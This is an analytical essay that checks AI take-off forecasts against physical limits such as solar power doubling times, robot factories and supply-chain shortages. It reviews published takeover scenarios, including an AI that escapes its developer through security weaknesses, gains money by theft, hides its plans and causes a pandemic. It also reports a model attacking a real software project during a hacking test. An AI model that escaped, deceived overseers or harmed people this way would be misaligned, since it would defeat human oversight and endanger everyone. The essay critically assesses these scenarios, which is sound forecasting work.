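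Yudkowsky's supporters reply that diamondoid was only ever an example, and he has since said that he prefers to speak of "covalently bonded" bacteria. This is fair, because people have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible materials. But MIRI's list uses nanotechnology as its example because of the "pretty detailed analysis" of what it could do, and Drexler's best-known calculations are about stiff, dry machinery. They don't automatically apply to an unspecified material. If the most carefully studied example fails, the general claim becomes somewhat less credible, although it could still be true.

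Supporters add that a superintelligence would choose the easiest route. Modifying existing cells would probably be easier than replacing them with diamond, so some dangerous use of biology is more plausible than diamondoid bacteria. But modified cells alone wouldn't let an AI do without people, because it runs on chips and electricity, and no known organism can make a processor or maintain a power station.

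### What depends on the technology

If self-replicating nanomachines are impossible, or would take decades to develop, an AI loses its quickest route to independence. It would need people to supply its electricity and replace its chips until robots could do the work, and existing factories would have to build those robots first. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore have a reason to keep its human workers alive and cooperative, even if its aims were terrible. Developers might get years to discover those aims, though the AI could use that time to hide them.

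The scenario in which everyone dies without warning would also lose its main mechanism. The people GiveWell interviewed in 2015 thought dangerous progress was very unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless it came from a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They weren't considering a superintelligence, but an AI that needed many experiments would still leave more evidence than one that needed a single delivery of proteins.

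The case for a sharp left turn would be unaffected, and AI software could still improve very quickly. An AI could also seek power through existing computers, weapons and institutions, and one that didn't care about its own survival would have less reason to wait. If an AI did want to replace its human workers, the delay would depend on how fast ordinary robots and factories could multiply.

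## Robots, factories and energy

Few people have calculated how fast robots and factories could multiply, or how long a huge workforce of AIs would take to build any particular technology, as Epoch AI pointed out in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026). Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. But some people, including the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, have also argued that nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft would follow in a year or two. They assume that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding technology back, and Epoch AI thinks somebody should check that assumption.

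It proposes doing so in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward.
2. State some assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

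One objection Epoch AI answers is that researchers have already done this. It replies that most have forecast economic growth instead, and the size of an economy doesn't show whether anyone in it can build a nanofactory. Others have done detailed engineering without asking how much AI would help. Armstrong and Sandberg, for example, used a 1980s probe design and a procedure for taking planets apart to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe.

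Epoch AI disagrees with people who think the future is too uncertain for such work. It points out that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. It admits that it picked a successful prediction, but adds that finding a workable route to a technology is easier than predicting when it will arrive.

Nobody knows how to model a superintelligence, so Epoch AI suggests modelling something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. But a superintelligence might still succeed where the expert-level AIs failed, so the method is better at showing that something could happen quickly than at showing that it couldn't.

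### Solar panels that last a year

Epoch AI knows of only one public example of this kind of analysis, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and calculates how fast it could reproduce.

The calculation starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, it pays back its energy in ten days. Even if everything else were free and all the power went into making more panels, their number couldn't double any faster than this:

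shortest doubling time = ln 2 × energy payback time ≈ 0.69 × 10 days ≈ 7 days

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panel has to last only one year, since a fleet that doubles every few weeks would soon consist almost entirely of new panels. It is a thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. Each square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.08 MJ to make.

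200 watts of average sunlight × 25% efficiency × 0.8 for dirt, heat and other losses = 40 watts

4.08 MJ ÷ 40 watts ≈ 1.2 days

The panel therefore generates as much energy as was used to make it in little more than a day. But an economy also needs power at night and in places without much sun. When Binder adds batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into making cables, converters and power lines. He chose batteries that turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. They return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them, but the ore is almost free.

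Binder then adds the time and energy that the simple calculation leaves out.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, batteries and power lines | 7 days |
| Also the time it takes to process the materials | 9 days |
| Also the energy and time it takes to build the factories | 16 days |

These figures assume that the factories are next to each other. Even if materials were delayed by up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time for each of his four designs would still be about a month at most.

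The most important assumption is that robots can do all the work, in any quantity. Distance also matters, because a 3,000-kilometre line would nearly triple the payback time to 28 days. Nobody has deployed this type of solar cell at scale, and researchers have tested a key battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, although it would have to last a year. Binder also used Claude to estimate the lightest possible plant for each of 36 manufacturing processes, and some of the estimates are optimistic. He assumes that delivery vehicles take 38 days to handle as much energy as went into building them, whereas the figure for American trucking is 732 days. But using the American figure lengthens the doubling time by only about three days.

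Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so small differences in doubling time soon become enormous.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 7 million-fold | 5 months |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 5 years |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 10 years |
| 20 years | 1.04-fold | 200 years |

The last row is roughly the present pace. The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* that world electricity demand will grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026.

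Growth at the pace in the first row could not last a year. Binder calculates that his panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth. That is about 330 times his figure of 18 terawatts for current world energy use, so growth would have to stop after a little more than eight doublings. Iodine and caesium would run short sooner, at about 100 terawatts, when the panels would need more of them than miners can now profitably extract. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks other designs could avoid caesium.

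### Better software, better chips and more chips

Binder's estimate covers only energy, and he thinks robots and chips might be harder to multiply because their supply chains are longer. Chips matter most for the speed of AI progress. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops that could increase effective compute, one of which is AI improving its own software.

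| What AI improves | Work that AI takes over | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | about 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | about 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Mining, and building and running chip factories | about 80% | 5 orders of magnitude on Earth |

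A software explosion needs only the first loop. What Forethought calls an AI-technology explosion also requires AI to design better chips, and a full-stack explosion requires robots to build the chip factories too. The chance of acceleration rises to about 75 per cent with two loops and 90 per cent with all three, leaving aside regulation and war. Chip production gets the highest chance because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, whereas twice as many researchers don't always make twice as many discoveries. But it would start last and be slow at first, since a new chip factory takes years to build.

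These estimates weaken the argument that a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion. If the software loop stopped after a thousandfold gain, for example, progress could slow for a while and then accelerate again as robots built more chip factories. Cotra describes a similar view in *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She calls it a "slow" take-off, although it would still make the world unrecognisable within years of AI automating science.

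The estimates of how far each loop could go are very rough. For software, Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10²⁹ operations to train. A person learns with about 10²⁴, so software could become five orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched the brain, and Forethought guesses that seven more are possible beyond that. But Anthropic reported in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If AI matched top experts with 10²⁷, the possible gain would shrink from 12 orders of magnitude to ten. That is still a ten-billionfold gain, but seven of those ten orders of magnitude come from Forethought's guess about how far software could surpass the brain.

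The figure for chip technology is better supported because it comes from Landauer's limit on the energy that ordinary computers must use. But only two of its six orders of magnitude seem achievable with present kinds of chip.

Energy sets the limit on chip production, and Binder's figures can be used to check that limit. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or about 55 gigawatts on average. Five orders of magnitude more, or a hundred thousand times as much, is 5,500 terawatts. Generating that would require covering more than nine-tenths of the world's land with Binder's panels. AI used only part of the 2025 electricity, and more efficient chips would allow more computing on the same power. Still, the last of the five tenfold increases would leave little land for anything else. Forethought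 adds nine more orders of magnitude for an AI that captured all the sun's energy in space.

### Robots that build robots

The third loop is part of a period, described in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), in which robots and factories produce more robots and factories at an accelerating rate. At first, people would still do the physical work. AI systems could watch them through cameras and advise them, which might double their output. Better-run companies might triple that output, and office workers who moved into manual jobs could double it again. Forethought estimates the combined gain at roughly tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work, and very small machines might eventually replace the robots.

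Forethought estimates how long a fully robotic workforce would take to double for the first time. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its own physical capital each year, so it could replace that capital in about two years. Good management by AI might cut that time to a year or less.

The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000, works day and night, and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But a rapidly growing industry has to build new factories, which costs much more than using existing ones, and building them quickly costs even more. Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one because AI would make designing and managing robots cheaper. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

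The pace could then increase. Costs in many industries fall as companies gain experience, and Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. It estimates the eventual maximum pace by comparison with animals. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions, and fruit flies in days. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence because nobody knows whether they apply to machines.

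A reader of *The industrial explosion* on the forum LessWrong objected that solar-powered factories would first have to collect the energy to make their daughter factories' panels. Binder took this limit into account and calculated a doubling time of 16 days, which would allow robots to multiply as fast as rats but not as fast as fruit flies. Even without storage or long power lines, his shortest doubling time is about nine days. He can't rule out a doubling time of several days for advanced nanotechnology that did everything locally.

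### Scaling the whole supply chain

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made the best-known objection to robot factories in *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024), a review of an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner expected the largest AI computing clusters to use 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030, and imagined robot factories quickly covering the Nevada desert. Hossenfelder agreed that AI would soon outsmart people and improve its own algorithms. But she objected that robots need materials to build factories, and if other robots mine and transport those materials, somebody has to build those robots too.

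She argued that a company can't make far more of one advanced product unless its suppliers make more of every component. That would mean changing most of the economy, and officials would have to approve the plans and people would have to carry them out. She noted that CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider. She expected the robot revolution to take decades at best.

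*The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder's study of the wider economy, shows how much of this delay comes from the supply chain. The US government publishes tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the machines and buildings each one uses. Binder uses them to find the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could grow together. The calculation includes both the extra machinery that steel mills need and the extra steel that machine makers need.

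*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) finds that an economy in which robots and AI did all the work could double in about a year, even without new technology. The present economy can't grow this fast because new factories are useless without people to staff them. Binder argues that robots would remove this limit because factories could then make workers as well as machines. A $30,000 robot that replaced a person earning $30 an hour and worked around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. According to the economists Trammell and Korinek, fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if AI did no research.

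Under less favourable assumptions the economy would grow more slowly, but still faster than Hossenfelder expects. If people consumed half of its output, it would double every 20 months. If it gave up fossil fuels and used today's methods of generating clean electricity, doubling would take closer to two years.

Other production methods could speed up growth. A 30-year machine is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy would grow a billionfold during the machine's lifetime. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would do better. Some old methods would too. For example, a steel mill from 1947 used many more workers but less machinery than a modern one. Binder estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 3* that the economy could double in four to eight months with changes like these.

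But today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery for rapid growth, so it would first have to change what it produces. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* starts from this mix of industries and estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again. This supports part of Hossenfelder's objection, because the supply chain does cause a delay of years, but it counts against her estimate of decades if robots can do all the work.

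The disagreement is now about that condition. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that explosive growth is restrained by "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else because machines are still bad at them. Binder replies that people could move from automated jobs to the remaining ones. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer for tasks that most people can learn, but it is less helpful if the remaining task is adjusting the most advanced chip-making machines. That takes rare skills which, as Reed argued about TSMC, nobody has fully written down.

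Readers of Binder's first essay raised a similar doubt about chips. One thought it plausible that cutting-edge chip factories would be the main bottleneck, because they are complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips make up only a small share of the necessary capital, so the economy could start building more chip factories early enough to make up for the delay. He admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that his figures might not show a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This leaves a gap in his argument, because a small industry can hold up a large one if nothing can replace its product.

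Another reader asked who would buy all the output, since people don't want a new car every other day. Most buyers in such an economy would be companies and governments that wanted more machines, for profit or for an arms race. The input-output tables don't show whether they would keep investing on this scale, which depends on people's decisions. The person who shared Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on a forum commented more broadly that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

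### Shortages in late 2026

So far, the AI boom looks more like what Hossenfelder describes than what Binder describes. In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice the 2025 figure (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, doubling about every three years. Binder's solar system would double about 70 times as fast.

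Aschenbrenner's forecast also looks too high. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI data centres have a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Aschenbrenner expected a single cluster to use twice as much by 2030.

Physical shortages are a bigger constraint than money. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projected that this would rise by a further 75 per cent in 2026. Yet the June slides *Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) kept the outlook for 2030 close to the previous year's because of shortages of equipment and grid connections. Companies also can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, or enough advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one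 unit.

*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article, gives waiting times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. Some companies have tried to avoid the grid by generating power at their data centres. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of this capacity, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction.

Binder reports that robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Cheap robots won't start an industrial explosion until their software can do most factory jobs, and Binder says current AI isn't close to doing all the work people can do. He cites a 2025 Epoch AI analysis which found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. His own model reaches 20 million robots about four years after full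 automation, so the early part of his forecast doesn't require an impossible number of robots.

### Limits that people can change

Binder points out that the long delays for gas turbines and transformers come mostly from the queue of earlier orders, so a five-year wait for a turbine doesn't mean that it takes five years to make. Manufacturers could shorten the queue by building more factories, though they may hesitate if they fear that the boom will end. Physical limits, by contrast, can't be removed with any amount of money or political will.

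| Limit | What sets it | How tight it is |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to make metals from ore | Physics | The best iron and aluminium plants are already within about a factor of two of the minimum |
| Time to process materials | Mostly physics | Refining copper takes about a week, and most other steps take hours |
| Sunlight on land | Physics | About 330 times present world energy use with Binder's panels |
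| Turbines, transformers and memory | Supply chains | Buyers wait one to five years |
| Grid connections | Permits, rules and construction | More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting |
| Building new factories | Investment and construction | Most take one to two years, but Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days |

The grid figure comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, and covers power plants and storage as well as large users such as data centres. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of the waiting projects in the near term. Connecting nearly two-thirds of the queue may therefore depend on rule changes and existing equipment.

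The limits that matter most today come mostly from supply chains and institutions. Physical limits would still allow an economy to grow far faster than any has before. Today's supply and institutional limits could easily hold back AI for the rest of the decade, which is long enough to prove a forecast of catastrophe within two years wrong. But they aren't a reason to think rapid growth is impossible once robots can do the work.

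Governments could also keep some limits in place, for example by restricting how many robot factories companies may build. Binder doubts that this would work for long, because any country that refused the restrictions would soon become much richer and better armed. If economies doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rivals.

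## Published take-off scenarios checked step by step

A forecast of catastrophe depends on how fast factories can multiply only if it requires new factories. Three detailed scenarios from 2025 differ greatly in how much they rely on new factories. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story about an AI that escapes from its developer and works in secret. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects a new kind of AI that needs so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups could train it.

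### Superintelligence in nine months

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. The scenario has two endings, and the darker one goes as follows.

| Step | Time in the scenario | Main resource | Existing means or new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over programming for AI research | By March 2027 | 200,000 copies of one model | Existing kinds of chip, new forms of memory and training |
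| AI surpasses humans at all mental work | March to December 2027 | Up to 400,000 copies, and chips for experiments | Existing kinds of chip, new algorithms |
| AI gains the trust of its company and the government | November 2027 to mid-2028 | Good advice and access to officials | Existing means |
| Robots and factories multiply | 2028 to 2030 | Trillions of dollars, human workers, converted factories | Existing industry at first, then much better robots |
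| The American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor | 2029 | A treaty | A reliable way to give an AI chosen aims |
| The successor kills nearly everyone | Mid-2030 | Weapons and drones | Known kinds of weapon, advanced robots |

The first two steps depend on the research feedback loop. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4. Each is better at AI research than any human and runs at about 50 times human speed, so together they do the work of 15 million top researchers. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they have to wait for experiments, so the scenario does account for scarce chips. But in Davidson's formula for labour and compute, a 50-fold speed-up requires ρ to be above about −0.18, even with unlimited labour. Nearly the whole range of economists' estimates from other industries is too low to allow this speed-up, while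 most of the range Davidson guesses for AI research, −0.2 to 0, is high enough.

The time between models is also very short. Agent-5 replaces Agent-4 after about two months, whereas Forethought estimates that training a leading model from scratch takes about three months. OpenBrain avoids some of this delay by training its models almost continuously instead of starting again. AI 2027 estimates that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

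Physical limits hardly affect the third step. Agent-5 gains influence through office politics and lobbying, and "AI 2027" says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. The step does require very fast adoption. In the scenario, the US Department of Defense is slow to adopt AI in 2026 because of its procurement rules, but by early 2028 most senior officials treat Agent-5 as a trusted adviser.

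Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would object here, because they argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. An AI that only gives advice can spread much faster than the self-driving cars Narayanan and Kapoor studied earlier, since an official can start using it in an afternoon. But letting it run weapons or waive factory permits requires many more people to consent, and *AI 2027* relies on fear of China to secure that consent.

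The fourth step is ambitious but not absurd. In the scenario, special economic zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That rate, 12 million a year, is within the range Epoch AI considered plausible for 2030 if demand surged. The robot economy doubles in about a year or slightly less, close to Forethought's and Binder's estimates.

The last stretch looks too fast even by the scenario's own figures. In the scenario, economic growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, starting from a doubling time of about 20 years.

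20 years ÷ 10^1.5 ≈ 7.6 months

That allows about two doublings between the end of 2028 and early 2030. Robot production would rise to about four million a month, and the world would have very roughly 30 million of the new robots, or one for every 270 people. Yet in the story, the robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean by then. That would require doubling times of weeks, which the authors expect only from very advanced machines. Slower growth would delay the ending by years, but it wouldn't restore control to humans, who have probably lost it by the end of 2027, before the zones exist.

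### How the dated predictions have held up

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario twice. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent. The table combines these results with evidence from earlier sections.

| Prediction | What happened |
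|---|---|
| AI agents are useful but unreliable in 2025 | Broadly right |
| AI companies automate much of their programming in early 2026 | Right |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| AI scores 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5 per cent |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
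| AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Anthropic put its own research speed-up at probably less than twofold in August |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About right |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| OpenBrain can keep out top criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI weren't secure enough |

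Training compute also differed from the scenario, though this is harder to grade. In the scenario, OpenBrain had trained a model with 10²⁷ operations by late 2025 and was building data centres for runs of 10²⁸. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶. AI has kept fairly close to the predicted pace even though some of the leading models used much less training compute than the scenario assumed. This weakens the objection that such progress needs enormous new training runs.

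The authors' forecasts have moved first later, then earlier. When they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later and moved later still during 2025. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August update changed this little, and put full automation of programming in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace.

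They have also made their model's take-off somewhat slower. Until recently, the model left out the time it takes to retrain an AI with new algorithms, the problem Ord raised about generation times. One of the forecasters, Brendan, now gives a 25 per cent chance that unknown delays of this kind will make the step from automated programming to AI that matches top experts take at least six months. Lifland adjusts the forecast towards a faster take-off, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

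Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent. Ege Erdil, the other guest in the debate, puts that chance at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

### Long shots and missing mechanisms

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, calls the scenario a work of fiction. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he objects that it depends on a chain of unlikely events. He supposes that there are eight, each with a 5 per cent chance, which he considers generous.

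0.05⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹, or about one in 26 billion

This result depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent chance assigned to each event. At 50 per cent each, the answer would be 0.4 per cent, and at 80 per cent it would be 17 per cent. The events aren't independent, since AI that can do research makes most of the later steps more likely. A catastrophe could also happen without following this exact script. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how much detail it contained. Adding detail always lowers the probability of a story. Marcus's calculation is a good reason not to treat *AI 2027* as a literal prediction, but it is little help in estimating the chance of some other AI takeover.

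Marcus's complaint about mechanisms is better. Agent-2 improves largely by training on data that earlier models produced. He points out that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody knows how to produce reliable data on the effects of a 30 per cent tariff or a drone war between India and Pakistan. Reed later made a similar argument about practice and missing records. In the scenario, models learn to judge more subjective work well enough to train on it, with no explanation of how.

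Marcus also dismisses "neuralese", the breakthrough behind Agent-3, as science-fiction jargon, which is unfair because *AI 2027* describes a specific mechanism. A model that reasons in text passes its thoughts forward one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. Neuralese feeds the model's internal state, which contains thousands of numbers, directly back into the model, and this could transmit more than 1,000 times as much information. As far as the authors knew in 2025, no leading company had done this, probably because it makes training less efficient. They guessed that it would become worthwhile by April 2027.

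Other parts of Marcus's critique now look wrong. He expected AI agents to remain in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development.

In his 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues against the research speed-up, calling a rise from twice to 100 times today's pace very unlikely. AI systems may get very good at lowering a model's loss or making chips run efficiently, but Lambert thinks progress depends more on people exploring data and following hunches. When his team trained Tülu 3, a small instruction-following dataset unexpectedly improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find rather than something a program could have reached by steadily improving a score.

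AI systems doing research could also make lucky discoveries, but only by training models, so Lambert's example supports the argument that chips limit the speed-up. He also doubted that companies would give these systems billions of dollars' worth of computing to use freely, and suggested watching whether the share of compute that companies spend on research falls. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for its own programming grew 100-fold in six months. This suggests that companies are more willing to let AI use their compute than he expected, although people still direct most of that work.

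Lambert's account of robotics has proved more accurate. Robots have different bodies and controls, their parts wear out, and a model has to keep learning just to maintain its performance. He expected similarly slow progress whenever developers trained AI to act in new physical settings. That would mainly delay the scenario's fourth step.

### Test scores and effects on the world

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which describes what the group thinks should happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, then hand control to AI systems that people have learned to trust. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls the plan a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

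The project paid a part-time consultant to criticise the plan and to publish any remaining objections. One is that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they merely consider realistic. In the plan, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and the handover comes a year later. The consultant would prefer a much slower handover, because most people couldn't understand and consent to one so quickly. The consultant also thinks the authors exaggerate the race with China, and expects AI to cause so much political trouble inside both countries that both governments will want to be cautious.

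The critic's most relevant objection to fast take-off is that AI has changed the world less than its test scores would have led people to expect. If researchers had seen today's scores 10 or 20 years ago, the critic argues, they would have imagined AI holding political power, making far-reaching scientific breakthroughs or replacing much of the office workforce. On this view, anyone who predicts sudden dominance should explain why the next decade won't show the same gap between scores and effects. One cause the critic suggests is that models may rely more on memory than people do, and so generalise less well than their scores imply. Others are that a few tasks AI can't do may hold up the rest, or that clever workers may fail to build on each other's results, as has sometimes happened in psychology.

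Kokotajlo replied that speeding up AI research is itself an effect on the world, and probably the most important one. He added that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. AI's recent results in mathematics also belong on the critic's list of breakthroughs, but most have changed little outside mathematics, which is the kind of gap the critic describes.

The critic's forecast is slow only in comparison with *AI 2027*. The critic expects that in 10 to 20 years, control over AI will be about as important to world politics as control over the American or Chinese military is today.

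### An AI that escapes and hides

Yudkowsky and Soares present their story as one illustration of how a superhuman AI might win, and expect real events to unfold differently. In the story, a company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable. The story gives the order of events, but its timetable is much looser than that of *AI 2027*.

| Step | When it happens | Main resource | Existing means or new technology |
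|---|---|---|---|
| Sable works on hard mathematics and secretly makes plans of its own | One night | About 200,000 AI chips | Existing chips, new forms of memory and reasoning |
| It gets a copy of itself out of the company | After Galvanic puts it to work | Weaknesses in computer security | Existing means |
| It gains money, computing power and human helpers | After the escape | Theft, paid work and persuasion | Existing means |
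| It causes a pandemic | Once it has enough influence | Existing laboratories and people who don't know its purpose | Existing equipment, but more biological skill than anyone has shown |
| Survivors rely on AI and build more chips and robots | During the recovery | The surviving economy | Existing industry, better robots |
| It makes itself much smarter and no longer needs people | At the end | Large amounts of computing | New algorithms and molecular machines |

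Unlike in Yudkowsky's older story about diamondoid bacteria, molecular machines come last in this one, when Sable is already very powerful. If self-replicating nanomachines turned out to be impossible, Sable would have to keep using robots and factories, but its earlier gains would remain.

The weakest physical step is the pandemic. Biological results are uncertain, and an AI that can't test its work openly may fail or leave evidence. The plan would also endanger the people who keep Sable's chips running. Enough people would have to survive to run power stations and chip factories, but not so many that they could investigate. Sable therefore has to predict how an economy would respond to a disaster that has never happened, which seems at least as hard as the biology.

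The AI's escape is easier to believe now that Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's hacking test, although that model had open internet access and was pursuing its assigned task. The scenario, however, requires an AI that forms a secret plan of its own, hides it through further training and then pursues it for a long time.

### Superintelligence on a gaming computer

Byrnes agrees with *AI 2027* that a take-off could be very fast, but for a nearly opposite reason. In Bostrom's terms, Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to be hard to improve, but they expect the effort put into improving it to grow faster than the difficulty. Byrnes expects that AI will become easy to improve once someone discovers the right kind of learning algorithm. He thinks today's language models use the wrong kind and will never become superintelligent.

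| Step | Time allowed | Main resource | Existing means or new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone discovers a brain-like way of learning | Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years until AGI | Researchers working with small models | A new algorithm |
| Developers turn it from a curiosity into superintelligence | 0 to 2 years | 0 to 30 person-years of research | The same algorithm |
| They train it from scratch to adult human level | About two weeks per run | Roughly one gaming processor's worth of computing, or several running in parallel | Existing chips |
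| It overpowers all competitors | Probably months | Chips, money and people it can influence | Existing means, perhaps new technology |
| It runs the world without people | After very little preparation | Hundreds of millions of copies | Existing chips, new robots or other machines |

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome and changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet it let people invent farming and rockets. People can learn to operate a new machine without a redesigned brain. Byrnes expects the same of the new AI, so he thinks developers wouldn't need separate research for each job.

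His figure for computing can be checked against the brain estimates in Cannell's argument. At the low end, 32 years of human learning corresponds to about 10²³ operations. A good gaming processor performs very roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second.

10²³ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10⁹ seconds ≈ 32 years

Developers would need about 800 such processors to finish in two weeks, which a small company could afford. At the high end of the range, 10²⁵ operations, they would need about 80,000, still far fewer than the largest AI companies have. One gaming processor is therefore enough only if the new algorithm learns with much less computation than these estimates assume.

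Running the copies wouldn't be a problem either. If one human-level mind takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, the world's 44 million H100-equivalents could in principle run about 440 million copies, which matches Byrnes's expectation. Slow memory would lower that number, and the AI would first have to gain control of the chips.

Hardware limits are therefore a weak objection to this scenario, which depends mostly on an algorithm that nobody has found. Byrnes admits that inventors rarely overlook something so profitable for so long, but points to wheels on suitcases as an exception. He also compared the search to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproven despite a $1 million prize, and suggested that a hard problem may still have an elegant solution. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the hypothesis in more than 250,000 pages. A shorter proof may exist, but so far the example better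 fits the view that hard problems have complicated solutions.

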